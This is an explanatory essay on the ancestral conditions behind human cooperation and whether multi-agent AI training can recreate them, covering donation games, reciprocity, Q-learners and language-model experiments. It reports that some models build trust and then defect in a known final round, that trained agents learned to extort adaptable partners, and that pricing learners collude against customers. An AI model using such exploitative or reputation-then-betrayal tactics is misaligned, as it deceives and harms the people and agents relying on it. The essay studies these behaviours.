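# The conditions under which human cooperation evolved, and whether AI training environments can recreate them

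## Cooperation problems and the setting in which humans evolved

Cooperating means giving something up or taking a risk so that someone else benefits, usually in the hope that everyone ends up better off. Biologists have long found it puzzling, because evolution should favour individuals who accept the benefits without helping others. Humans share food, look after other people's children and keep agreements with non-relatives far more than other primates do. Most explanations point to the setting in which humans evolved: who lived with whom, how often they met, and what they needed from each other.

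AI developers face a related problem. They build systems that bargain with, buy from and work alongside people and other AI systems. They also largely choose the training environment, which consists of the tasks, partners, rules and rewards the systems learn from. If humans became cooperative because of their surroundings, a developer might try to copy those surroundings. Whether that could work depends on how the surroundings affected human cooperation and how closely machine training resembles evolution.

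### Two kinds of problem

The donation game is a minimal model of cooperation. Each of two players can give up c points so that the other gains a larger number, b. Here, c is 1 and b is 3. A player cooperates by giving up the point and defects by keeping it. The table lists the player's own payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
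| Player defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3. If the partner defects, cooperating earns −1 and defecting earns 0. In both cases, defecting earns 1 point more, which is the cost c of cooperating. If the two will never meet again and nobody is watching, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate. Both defect and get 0, although they could have had 2 each.

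Economists call a two-player game with this structure a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is one of the social dilemmas, in which each party does better by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. The dilemma exists whenever b is larger than c, and mutual cooperation gives each player b − c. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) shows that once c equals b, no strategy can make cooperation the best reply, however long its memory.

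People cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma more than one might expect, given that each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which about 37 per cent of human choices in this game are cooperative.

In the stag hunt, by contrast, the only obstacle to cooperation is uncertainty about what the partner will do. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone, worth 1, or bring down a stag together, worth 3 to each. A hunter who goes for the stag while the other chases hares gets 0. Each hunter does best by matching the partner's choice, so a hunter who is sure the partner will join has no temptation to defect. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both hunting the stag or both hunting hares. If the partner joins with probability p, going for the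 stag yields 3p on average, so it is the better choice when p exceeds one third. If a hare is worth 2, p must exceed two thirds.

Researchers disagree about which game best models most of the cooperation problems our ancestors faced. Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012) argue in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* that Prisoner's Dilemmas arise only in special circumstances and that the stag hunt is the better model. This is part of their hypothesis that early humans came to need one another to get food. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020) pointed out in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* that research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several learners share an environment and affect each other's rewards, had concentrated on social dilemmas instead.

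The choice of game matters to anyone designing an environment. In a one-shot donation game, a player always does better by defecting, so the designer has to add something to make cooperation worthwhile. In a stag hunt, the learners only have to get from the worse stable outcome to the better one. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, simulated learners that began by hunting hares. The learners switched to stag sooner when each update drew on fewer sampled interactions, because small samples are noisy and the noise moved them away from hunting hares. The analysis also predicts that learners will spend more of their time cooperating when hunting stag has the higher expected payoff against a partner equally likely to hunt stag or hare, as it does when a hare is worth 1.

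### The ancestral conditions, and how anyone knows about them

Explanations of human cooperation draw on eight conditions in particular.

| Condition | Proposed effect | Main kinds of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated interaction | A partner who will be back can return a favour or withhold the next one, so defection costs something later. | Mathematical models, and laboratory games with fixed or changing partners. |
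| Mutual dependence | People who need a partner to get food lose out when that partner goes hungry, so helping pays. | Experiments on children and chimpanzees, and observation of living foragers. |
| Small, structured groups | Cooperators meet other cooperators more often than chance would bring about, a tendency known as assortment. | Records of who lives with whom in forager camps, and models of structured populations. |
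| Scarcity and changing environments | Sharing insures against a bad day or season, and hard times can raise the return on joint work. | Climate records and fossils for the timing, living foragers for the sharing. |
| Equal power and vulnerability | A bully whom others can hurt or abandon has to leave them a share, which keeps them willing to join in. | Accounts of forager politics, and comparison with dominance among apes. |
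| Identity, memory and reputation | Third parties learn how someone behaved and treat that person accordingly. | Models, and experiments with people. |
| Dependent young | Children who cannot feed themselves for many years create a need for helpers besides the mother. | Studies of living foragers, and comparison with other primates. |
| Generational turnover | Newcomers learn the norms of their group, and norms that support cooperation can outlast the people who began them. | Models of cultural transmission, and comparison of norms across societies. |

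Researchers infer how ancestral humans lived from four kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness. They use living apes as stand-ins for the last common ancestor of humans and apes, but apes have kept evolving too. Bones, tools and food remains are better evidence of what people ate than of how they shared it. Researchers can use models to work out what could have happened under stated assumptions, but not what did happen. The richest evidence comes from people who still live, or recently lived, by hunting and gathering, but it is also the easiest to read too much into.

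Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, trace the standard picture of Late Pleistocene humans living in small, mobile, fairly equal bands to a 1966 symposium called Man the Hunter. They argue that the foragers this picture was based on are an unrepresentative sample. Farmers and states had already taken many of the best places to live, such as the Nile valley. Two studies found recent foragers on land as productive as that of farmers, but they left out industrial agricultural societies and measured plant growth, much of which in a rainforest is inedible wood. Contact with farmers also changed how foragers lived. The Penan of Borneo, once a textbook case of primitive nomads, seem to have moved around to collect rattan and beeswax for Chinese traders.

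Singh and Glowacki propose replacing the standard picture with a mixture, in which some Pleistocene people lived in large, settled and unequal communities and some cooperated in groups of hundreds. They can point to mass bison kills in Europe about 400,000 years ago as evidence of large-scale cooperation. The evidence for settlement is weaker. The oldest entry in their list of settled or semi-settled foragers dates from about 29,000 years ago. They extend the claim to 120,000 years ago based on signs that people were already exploiting the rich coasts where later foragers settled. That is also an inference, though a reasonable one. The dispute mainly affects group size, mobility and equality. A settled village still has familiar neighbours and slow-growing children, so several of the eight conditions hold whichever side is right.

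### Natural selection and reinforcement learning

Natural selection changes how common different genes are in a population. Genes help to build a brain rather than specifying each action. The brain learns over a lifetime, and the resulting behaviour affects how many copies of the genes reach the next generation. Reinforcement learning instead changes a single learner. The learner has a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. After each batch of experience, an algorithm shifts the policy towards behaviour that earned reward.

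In the donation game the two processes can look identical on paper. Suppose a fraction x of a large population cooperates with everyone and partners meet at random. Cooperators earn 3x − 1 on average and defectors earn 3x. The gap is always 1, and the standard equation for selection, the replicator equation, gives

dx/dt = −x(1 − x),

so cooperation dwindles towards zero from any starting mix. Now let x be the probability that one learner cooperates. Under some learning algorithms the same equation describes how its policy changes, a correspondence that Geng and colleagues take as their starting point. They also warn against leaning on it. A mechanism that lets cooperators spread by having more offspring, or more imitators, may fail to make cooperation the thing an individual learns from its own experience. Somebody has to check each mechanism again.

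Natural selection and AI training differ in speed and in what they act on. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares Darwinian adaptation, where inherited behaviour is fixed and better-adapted lines become more common, with Lamarckian adaptation, where individuals pass on what they have learned. It models a population facing a changed environment, with no social dilemma. In this model, Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. When individuals inherit learned improvements, the time needed no longer depends on how rare that behaviour was. AI training is closer to the Lamarckian case, since every copy of a model starts with everything training put into it. However, when agents in Lo and Zhao's model judge improvements by a faulty measure, searching harder brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner. While natural selection acts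 on how much organisms actually reproduce, AI training acts on a score that somebody wrote.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* uses such differences to argue against the whole idea of copying ancestral conditions. It is part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of advanced AI. It argues that evolution had to fit its results into a genome of about 750 megabytes, which had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. On this account, genes that made people care about their friends were a compact way of making them look like good friends. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts billions or trillions of parameters directly, so it has room for a huge stock of separate patterns and less need of such a shortcut. The companion concludes that putting AI agents in an imitation hunter-gatherer band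 will not produce recognisable humans.

The difference in capacity is real, but inferring a difference in character from it is conjecture. The companion grants that gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions. Experiments could measure how strong that bias is in social behaviour. The companion's harder point to answer is that biologists are still guessing at why humans came to value friendship, so a training environment that copies the known causes may well leave out an unknown one.

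A training run could also correspond to either human evolution or a single human lifetime. The usual analogy treats training as evolution and the trained model as the brain. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, instead compares the genome to the training code, learning within a lifetime to training, and the adult to the trained system, with engineers in the place of evolution. If Byrnes is right, an environment full of small bands and familiar partners imitates a childhood but does not supply what evolution gave the child beforehand, including what the child finds rewarding. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly proposes that evolution slowly sets the reward function and individuals learn to pursue that reward within their lifetimes. Researchers can nest the two processes, with an outer loop that alters the learner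 and an inner loop in which it learns, but this requires many lifetimes of training.

### Why a language model does not start from nothing

Many of the agents in recent experiments are large language models. A developer first trains a neural network to predict the next word in a large body of mostly human text, which produces a base model. In post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, adjusts it towards answers that people or other models rate highly, and applies reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Before such a model plays a donation game, it has therefore processed many accounts of people keeping promises, returning favours and cheating each other. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting text well requires modelling the people in it. For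 example, to continue a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, a base model has to represent his dilemma (in the continuation they print, he writes her a lukewarm reference). On their account, post-training then selects and refines one character, the assistant, from the many the model can already simulate, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

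A model can represent cooperation without being inclined to cooperate. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to predicting what drunk people will say without getting drunk. Post-training can also shift whatever human habits a base model has. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In almost every direct comparison, base models predicted people's choices better than their post-trained versions did. The differences were small on average, but larger in newer models.

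*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of seven small open models. In a three-player donation game lasting 200 rounds, with the most recent forty visible, the base models cooperated about 54 per cent of the time and the post-trained versions between 9 and 16 per cent. Some of the base models' cooperation may have been indifference, since their rate was close to the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random between two options, and it hardly moved when the researchers changed the payoffs. The gap may therefore overstate how much of an inherited willingness to cooperate was lost in post-training.

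Post-training does not always reduce cooperation. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games and found that cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The rate fell across successive generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's. An experiment that places a language model in a simulated band therefore measures the combined effects of the band and the model's earlier training.

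### Cooperative behaviour and cooperative disposition

A developer might want agents to cooperate while some condition holds. For instance, repeated meetings can make cooperation serve an agent's own interest, and a self-interested learner will then cooperate for as long as the meetings continue. That is enough for many purposes, provided the developer also controls the conditions of deployment, the system's use in the world after training. A more ambitious aim is a cooperative disposition, a tendency to cooperate that persists after the condition ends. Success at the first aim is weak evidence of success at the second, because agents with and without the disposition behave alike as long as cooperation serves their interest.

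*Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) distinguishes solutions tuned to past challenges, which fail when the environment changes, from general ones that carry over. Evolution can produce either kind. Human kindness to strangers may have carried over by accident. On the "big mistake" hypothesis, it is a small-group tendency that still operates in large, anonymous groups. The more ambitious developer is hoping for roughly this kind of accident.

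Cooperation can also appear without conditions that support it or a disposition to cooperate. Geng and colleagues studied learners that keep a running estimate of each action's value, usually choose the action with the highest estimate, and try a random action with probability ε. In the one-shot donation game, where defection always earns more, these learners could still settle into mostly cooperating if their initial estimates were optimistic enough and ε was below 1 − √(c/b). Here b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the donor, so the threshold is about 0.42 when b = 3 and c = 1. The learners cooperated because they had tried defection too rarely to learn that it earned more, and the cooperation vanished when they explored more.

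To tell whether cooperation reflects a disposition or only a response to some condition, an experimenter has to remove the condition. The last round of a game of known length removes the threat of retaliation. In Affonso's ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in round 1 and more than half the time through round 9, then not at all in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 began near 100 per cent and still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent typically for people. Affonso interprets Claude's pattern as cooperation valued for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not have inferred what a final round implies.

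In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when the experimenters kept shuffling partners. So about half of the human cooperation depended on having a fixed partner. Most of the language models changed their behaviour very little. Gemma's cooperation fell from 93 to 88 per cent, Qwen cooperated in every round under both arrangements, and Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners than with a fixed one. Qwen's constant cooperation could reflect a disposition to cooperate, but it could equally reflect a failure to register that the partners had changed, and the cooperation rate alone cannot distinguish the two.

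## Repeated interaction between the same partners

The usual explanation for why people cooperate more with a fixed partner is direct reciprocity, in which the prospect of meeting again makes cooperation worthwhile. Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that natural selection could favour costly help between non-relatives in this way. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton worked out the conditions for this in 1981, using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

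### How likely another round has to be

Suppose two players meet in the donation game, and after each round there is a probability w that they will play again. One of them plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever the partner did in the previous one. A partner who always cooperates earns b − c in every round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), so the total is (b − c)/(1 − w). A partner who always defects gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore better when

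(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, or equivalently w > c/b.

Cooperating costs c now and brings b in the next round, if there is one. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation breaks even when the chance of another round is one-third, which means a relationship lasts only one and a half rounds on average. Above that threshold, more complicated strategies, such as alternating between defection and cooperation, earn less than steady cooperation.

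A high enough w lets cooperation last but does not get it started. Among players who always defect, a lone cooperator loses c in the first round and gets nothing back, so universal defection is also stable, no matter how likely another round is.

The result also depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. In a game of exactly ten rounds, a self-interested player defects in round 10, because the partner has no later round in which to respond. Both players can foresee this, so nothing they do in round 9 can affect round 10, and they defect in round 9 as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the start. Experimenters avoid the problem by ending the game at random. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on such experiments and reports that people cooperate more when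 another round is more likely and when mutual cooperation pays more.

Tit-for-tat became famous through the computer tournaments that Axelrod ran in the late 1970s and early 1980s. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that it beat far more elaborate programs in them. Another strategy, grim trigger, cooperates until someone defects, then always defects. A third, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and switches if the partner defected. All three start by cooperating, and a player needs to remember only the previous round to use them.

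| What happened in the last round | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Only the partner defected | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Only the player defected | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Both defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

The strategies differ most after a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting on each other until another accident happens. Two grim-trigger players stop cooperating altogether. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift both defect once and then go back to cooperating. Against a partner who always defects, however, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every second round and loses c each time.

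### Agents that learn instead of evolving

Geng and colleagues asked whether direct reciprocity still works for reinforcement learners. As in the team's one-shot game, the learners use Q-learning, which means they estimate the value of each action and occasionally explore at random. Here, each learner sees what both players did in the previous round and learns which move earns more reward after each of the four possible combinations.

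The estimates include future reward, weighted by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a point in the next round counts for 0.9 of a point now. The discount factor takes the place of w, and Kasberger and colleagues note that the two are strategically equivalent for risk-neutral players. A round that is certain to happen but counts for 90 per cent has the same weight in a decision as a round that counts in full but has a 90 per cent chance of happening.

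The stability test applies to a rule that both players follow. For each of the four situations, it compares the long-run reward from cooperating this once with the reward from defecting this once, assuming both players return to the rule afterwards. Geng and colleagues prove that if the rule prescribes the better move in all four situations, learners who start close to it will settle back into it. If it prescribes the worse move in even one, they cannot settle there. The same test works for actor-critic learning, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

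With little exploration, the calculation for grim trigger is the same as before. A single defection earns b in that round and nothing afterwards, so grim trigger is stable when γ is above c/b, which is one third when b = 3 and c = 1.

Win-stay, lose-shift requires more patient players because its punishment lasts only one round. A player who keeps cooperating earns 2 now and 2 in the next round, while one who defects earns 3 now and 0 in the next round, after which both players cooperate again. Cooperation is better when 2 + 2γ is more than 3, so γ must exceed one half. In general, γ must exceed c/(b − c). Since γ is below 1, this is possible only if b is more than twice c.

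Tit-for-tat fails the test at every discount factor. Against a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 1 now and makes the partner cooperate next round, which is worth 3γ. These amounts are the same whatever happened in the last round, because the partner's next move depends only on the player's current one. If γ is above one third, the player should cooperate in all four situations, including after being cheated, when a tit-for-tat player would defect. If γ is below one third, the player should always defect. A patient learner paired with tit-for-tat therefore learns to stop retaliating. Unconditional cooperation is not stable either, because defection earns more against a partner who never retaliates.

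This does not contradict Axelrod and Hamilton. Learners that explore can discover that retaliating is sometimes a bad move, because exploring leads them into situations that two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes never reach.

Tit-for-tat did appear in one of Geng and colleagues' simulations, where agents learned to choose among 100 ready-made strategies instead of single moves, with b = 5 and c = 1. The population moved from always defecting to tit-for-tat, and then to a more generous version that cooperates about a quarter of the time after a defection. It then cycled among generous, unconditional and contrarian strategies while cooperation stayed near 100 per cent. So tit-for-tat may help a population move away from defection even though other strategies later replace it.

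Exploration shifts the other thresholds. With b = 3, c = 1 and one move in ten chosen at random, the formulas in Geng and colleagues show that win-stay, lose-shift is stable when γ is above about 0.65, and grim trigger only when γ is between about 0.39 and 0.97. Grim trigger has an upper limit because two players stuck in defection can escape if both happen to cooperate at once. A very patient learner benefits from cooperating until that happens, so it abandons the punishment that grim trigger depends on. In simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, pairs of learners that began by always defecting moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Always defecting was also stable, but noise from small samples moved the learners away from it, as it did in the stag hunt.

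Kasberger and colleagues tested Q-learners and people on the same twelve versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which combined four discount factors from 0.5 to 0.95 with three rewards for mutual cooperation. With standard settings, the learners cooperated less than people in all twelve versions, and significantly less in eight. People mostly used strategies from the tit-for-tat and grim-trigger families. The learners also used tit-for-tat, but they hardly ever used grim trigger and often used win-stay-lose-shift, which people rarely play. Some learned a previously undocumented rule of cooperating only if both players had defected in the previous round. Pairs following this rule cooperated every other round.

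The learners' preference for win-stay, lose-shift may explain part of the gap. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) gives the strategy's discount-factor threshold for any payoffs: the gain from defecting on a cooperator, divided by the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In Kasberger and colleagues' game, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 50, and mutual defection pays 25 each. When mutual cooperation pays 32, the threshold is 18/7, which no discount factor can reach. When it pays 48, the threshold is below 0.1. The strategies also changed when the experimenters re-matched learners between training games within larger groups. Grim trigger became common and the alternating rule disappeared.

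Many studies of cooperating Q-learners reduce exploration towards zero during training, which could produce cooperation that more exploration would undo. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) kept exploration constant and found that pairs could still spend most of their time on cooperative strategies. The researchers could predict fairly well when this would happen by checking whether the better move had a larger advantage over the other move under win-stay, lose-shift or under always defecting. A larger advantage is harder for random fluctuations to reverse.

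Economists study these learners because pricing programs that learn to keep prices high together are cooperating at customers' expense. Repeated play supports this kind of cooperation just as well as the kinds a developer might want.

### Episode length and discounting

In training, an episode is one run of the environment from start to reset. If every episode is a single round, the learner has no future reward to lose by defecting, so it will defect however high its discount factor is. If episodes continue at random with probability w and the learner also discounts by γ, the next round has weight wγ, and this product must exceed the threshold. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. A w of 0.6 and a γ of 0.5 each exceed it, but their product is 0.3, so cooperation fails.

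Developers usually set the discount factor (γ) per time step, and one exchange between agents may take many steps. If agents in a simulated world need 100 steps to gather food and decide whether to share it, a γ of 0.99 gives the next exchange a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. That is just enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, but too little for win-stay, lose-shift. At a γ of 0.98, the weight is 0.13, which is too little for either strategy. A discount factor close to 1 can therefore still leave the learner too short-sighted for reciprocity.

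Each agent also has to keep the same partner for the whole episode and see what that partner did. A fixed-length episode with a visible round counter encourages backward induction, so a random ending is safer. It is also closer to human life, because people seldom know which meeting with a neighbour will be the last. A favour should benefit the receiver by more than twice what the giver loses, because otherwise the more forgiving of the two stable cooperative rules is unavailable.

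### From extortion to cooperation

Even under all these conditions, always defecting remains stable, so something has to move the learners away from it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google did this by choosing the learners' training partners. They explain the result using extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012.

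An extortioner cooperates just often enough that the partner's best reply is to cooperate fully, and keeps most of the gains. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, for example, an extortioner could cooperate half the time after the partner cooperated and never after the partner defected. A partner who always cooperates loses 1 per round and receives 3 in half the rounds on average, so the partner averages 0.5 per round and the extortioner 2.5. A partner who always defects gets nothing beyond the first rounds, so cooperating is the better choice. In a long game, the extortioner earns five times as much as the partner, whatever the partner does, unless both earn nothing.

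Extortion works on a partner who adapts. It is a form of opponent shaping, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents* curriculum explains as choosing a best response to how the other agent learns instead of to its current behaviour. The curriculum compares this to dealing with a puppy, where one has to consider what it will learn from each encounter. Earlier methods for training agents to shape others either made assumptions about the partner's learning rule or separated the agents into fast learners and slow learners that shaped the fast ones. Weis and colleagues wanted a method that did neither.

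Their agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds with the payoffs of a donation game in which b = 2 and c = 1. Each learning agent was a small recurrent neural network that took in the whole history of the current game. It played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy, defined by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Agents were not told which kind of partner they had. The team trained them with either a standard actor-critic method or a new method in which the network learns to predict the course of the game and uses simulated continuations to choose better moves. Learners trained with either method came to cooperate with each other.

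To find out why, the team first trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to work out what sort of partner it had within a single game and shift towards the best reply. This is in-context learning, in which the agent's behaviour changes with what it has observed while the network's parameters stay the same.

The team then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, exploiting the frozen agent's readiness to adapt to push it into unequal cooperation. With the actor-critic method, the new agent scored about 1.25 points per round, more than the 1 point from mutual cooperation. With the predictive method, it scored about 0.9, less than from mutual cooperation but still more than the frozen agent.

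Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each tried to push the other towards cooperation and was adaptable enough to respond to the other's pressure. Both became more cooperative during a game, and the parameter updates then reinforced the change from one game to the next. In the mixed pool, all of this happens at once. Games against fixed strategies keep the agents adaptable, which leaves them open to extortion, and their attempts to extort each other move them towards cooperation.

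Two ablations, versions of the experiment with one ingredient removed, support this account. In one, the learners trained only against another learner, with no fixed partners. Without varied partners, training gave them no incentive to adapt, and they ended up defecting against each other. For the predictive method, this ablation also changed the pretraining data, so it removed slightly more than the fixed partners.

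In the other ablation, the pool stayed mixed, but the agents knew whom they were facing. At the start of each game, they received either the exact probabilities of their partner's fixed strategy or a marker showing that the partner was another learner. These agents also ended in mutual defection. Without this information, an agent has to watch its partner's moves and respond to them, because the partner might be a fixed strategy that rewards cooperation. Another learner can then influence how the agent plays. An agent that has the information can choose the best reply to each fixed strategy and play differently against other learners, without needing to respond to their moves. Two learners that cannot influence each other gain nothing by cooperating, so they defect.

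This result is weaker evidence against copying ancestral conditions than it may seem, because the ablation provided much more information than a partner's identity. It revealed a fixed partner's entire strategy in advance. People in a small band know exactly whom they are dealing with, but recognising a neighbour only lets them recall what that neighbour has done before.

The experiment used only one game and small networks, and it had a fixed last round. The authors treat 100 rounds as close enough to an endless game for networks of this size, but a more capable agent might count the rounds and defect near the end. The final step was also unreliable with the actor-critic method, where some pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation and then fell back into defection. The agents did not learn to cooperate with every partner, either. Partway through training in the mixed pool, they defected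 heavily against partners they had identified as fixed strategies unlike tit-for-tat.

### Language models in repeated games

Most studies of language-model agents test already trained models in repeated games rather than training them in those games. These studies measure how a model responds to repeated interaction, which may differ from what the model would learn if trained in such games.

Several language models do not cooperate more when another round is likelier, although they would if they followed the logic of direct reciprocity. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews experiments in which GPT-3.5 cooperated at high rates that barely changed with the chance of another round or the reward for cooperating. GPT-4 also did not respond to the chance of another round. *CoopEval* (2026) found that cooperation in repeated play was insensitive to this chance too.

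Yet some models behave as if they had learned reciprocity. Anwar and Georgalos had people play against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. The model opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten, and its play came closest to tit-for-tat. It rarely defected first, and when cooperation broke down, the person had almost always started it. But the model punished for longer than people did. Without conversation, people cooperated with the model in 49 per cent of rounds, and a single chat before the game raised this to 84 per cent. The experiment kept the chance of another round constant, so we cannot tell whether GPT-5.2 would have behaved differently if the game had been likely to end sooner.

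Affonso measured how often models cooperated after the other player had cooperated and after it had defected. For Claude Opus 4.6 the rates were 92.8 and 4.5 per cent, close to tit-for-tat. Google's Gemini 3 Flash cooperated less in both cases, at 83.6 and 0.3 per cent. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in either case, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2 per cent) than after cooperation (14.3 per cent). Pairing different models in the same repeated game can therefore lead to stable cooperation, permanent retaliation, or one player cooperating more often when the other defects.

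*The Memory Curse* (2026) found that agents cooperated less when they could recall more of the earlier play. It tested seven open models in four social dilemmas, with the same opponents throughout and a stated chance, typically 99 per cent, of another round. In theory, players can sustain cooperation by remembering only the last round, and a longer record may reduce cooperation by reminding agents of old defections. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), two of three small models sustained cooperation best when repeated play was combined with competition between groups. The third cooperated most with group competition alone, possibly because it understood the game less well.

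Models differ most when they know which round is the last. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, stopped cooperating in the final rounds of a ten-round game. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in round 10. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning often referred to trust and reputation through round 9, then used the language of strategy and defection in round 10. Under strict backward induction, they would have defected from the start. Their play instead resembles a known strategy of building a good reputation and exploiting it at the end.

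Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate of 56.9 per cent in the last round is hard to interpret because Affonso tested the model against fixed strategies, some of which always defect, and Claude seldom cooperates with a partner that has just defected. Some of the decline in its cooperation over the ten rounds may therefore have been retaliation, and it could be more willing to cooperate in the last round with a cooperative partner than the figure suggests. Affonso also ran only one trial per combination of game and opponent for most of the frontier models.

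Players seem to keep cooperating when they do not know which round is the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), games lasted 15 rounds, but the players saw only the number of the current round. Average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent through the final round. In the first version of the paper, the authors scored this as a departure from rational play. They later corrected this, because players cannot use backward induction without knowing when the game ends.

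## Mutual dependence

Direct reciprocity requires a partner who responds to how they were last treated. But when one person needs another, helping can benefit the helper even if the other never returns the favour. A hunter who can bring down large prey only with a companion goes without meat while that companion is ill, so feeding the companion is in the hunter's own interest. The hunter benefits if the companion recovers and hunts again, which the companion would want to do anyway.

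### When it pays to help a partner one needs

Gilbert Roberts turned this idea into a rule in 2005, and Tomasello and colleagues later built it into their account of human evolution. One's stake in a partner, s, is the share of the partner's gain or loss that comes back to oneself because one depends on that partner. If help costs c and gives the partner b, it pays when

sb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the stake has to exceed one third. Suppose two players in the donation game each have a stake of one half in the other, so each ends up with their own points plus half of the partner's. One player's payoffs are then:

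| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 + 1 = 3 | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Player defects | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 0 |

Cooperating now earns half a point more whatever the partner does, so there is no longer a dilemma. Tomasello and colleagues illustrate this with two thieves, one who picks locks and one who cracks safes. If neither can eat without the other, neither gains by going free while the other sits in jail. The example also suggests that dependence can support cooperation at other people's expense.

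In repeated play, the chance of another round also had to exceed one third, but future rounds favored cooperation only because the partner would respond to a defection. A stake in the partner makes helping worthwhile even if the partner never learns who helped.

Roberts's rule has the same form as Hamilton's rule, rb > c, which explains help between relatives. Relatedness, r, is how much more likely two partners are to share a gene than two random members of the population. It is one half for full siblings, so the rule favours giving up 1 unit of fitness to provide a sibling with 3. For first cousins it is one eighth, so the benefit would have to exceed 8. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) treats Roberts's rule as a generalisation of Hamilton's, since shared genes are only one of many reasons to have a stake in someone.

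*Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* (Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani, 2024) points out that relatedness stays fixed, while a stake can change with the situation. Two footballers who play for the same club but different countries need each other one week and oppose each other the next. Helping a relative spreads shared genes through the relative's offspring, whereas helping a needed partner benefits the helper if the partner stays alive and able to work. Dependence can also be one-sided. If a novice needs an expert more than the expert needs the novice, the novice has more reason to help.

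People cannot directly observe whether someone has a stake in their welfare. Barclay and colleagues propose that helping at a sacrifice serves as evidence of such a stake. In their model, this can be stable because someone who needs the recipient gains enough from being trusted to make up for the sacrifice, while someone who intends to betray the trust does not. They draw on the Martu, Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert. Martu women split their catch with their hunting partner and then share it with everyone in camp, so the better hunters often take little home. Generous women tend to hunt with other generous women. This fits the model, but we would also expect it if the women were simply choosing partners who share.

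A stake can be negative if one person's gain is another's loss. If the stake is below minus one third, a person benefits from spending 1 point to destroy 3 of the other person's points. Stewart and colleagues cite experiments in which herders living with persistent scarcity were twice as likely as better-off herders to destroy a partner's earnings for no gain. They also warn that a shared fate within a group can intensify competition with other groups. A developer who rewards agents as a team may therefore give each team a reason to harm its rivals.

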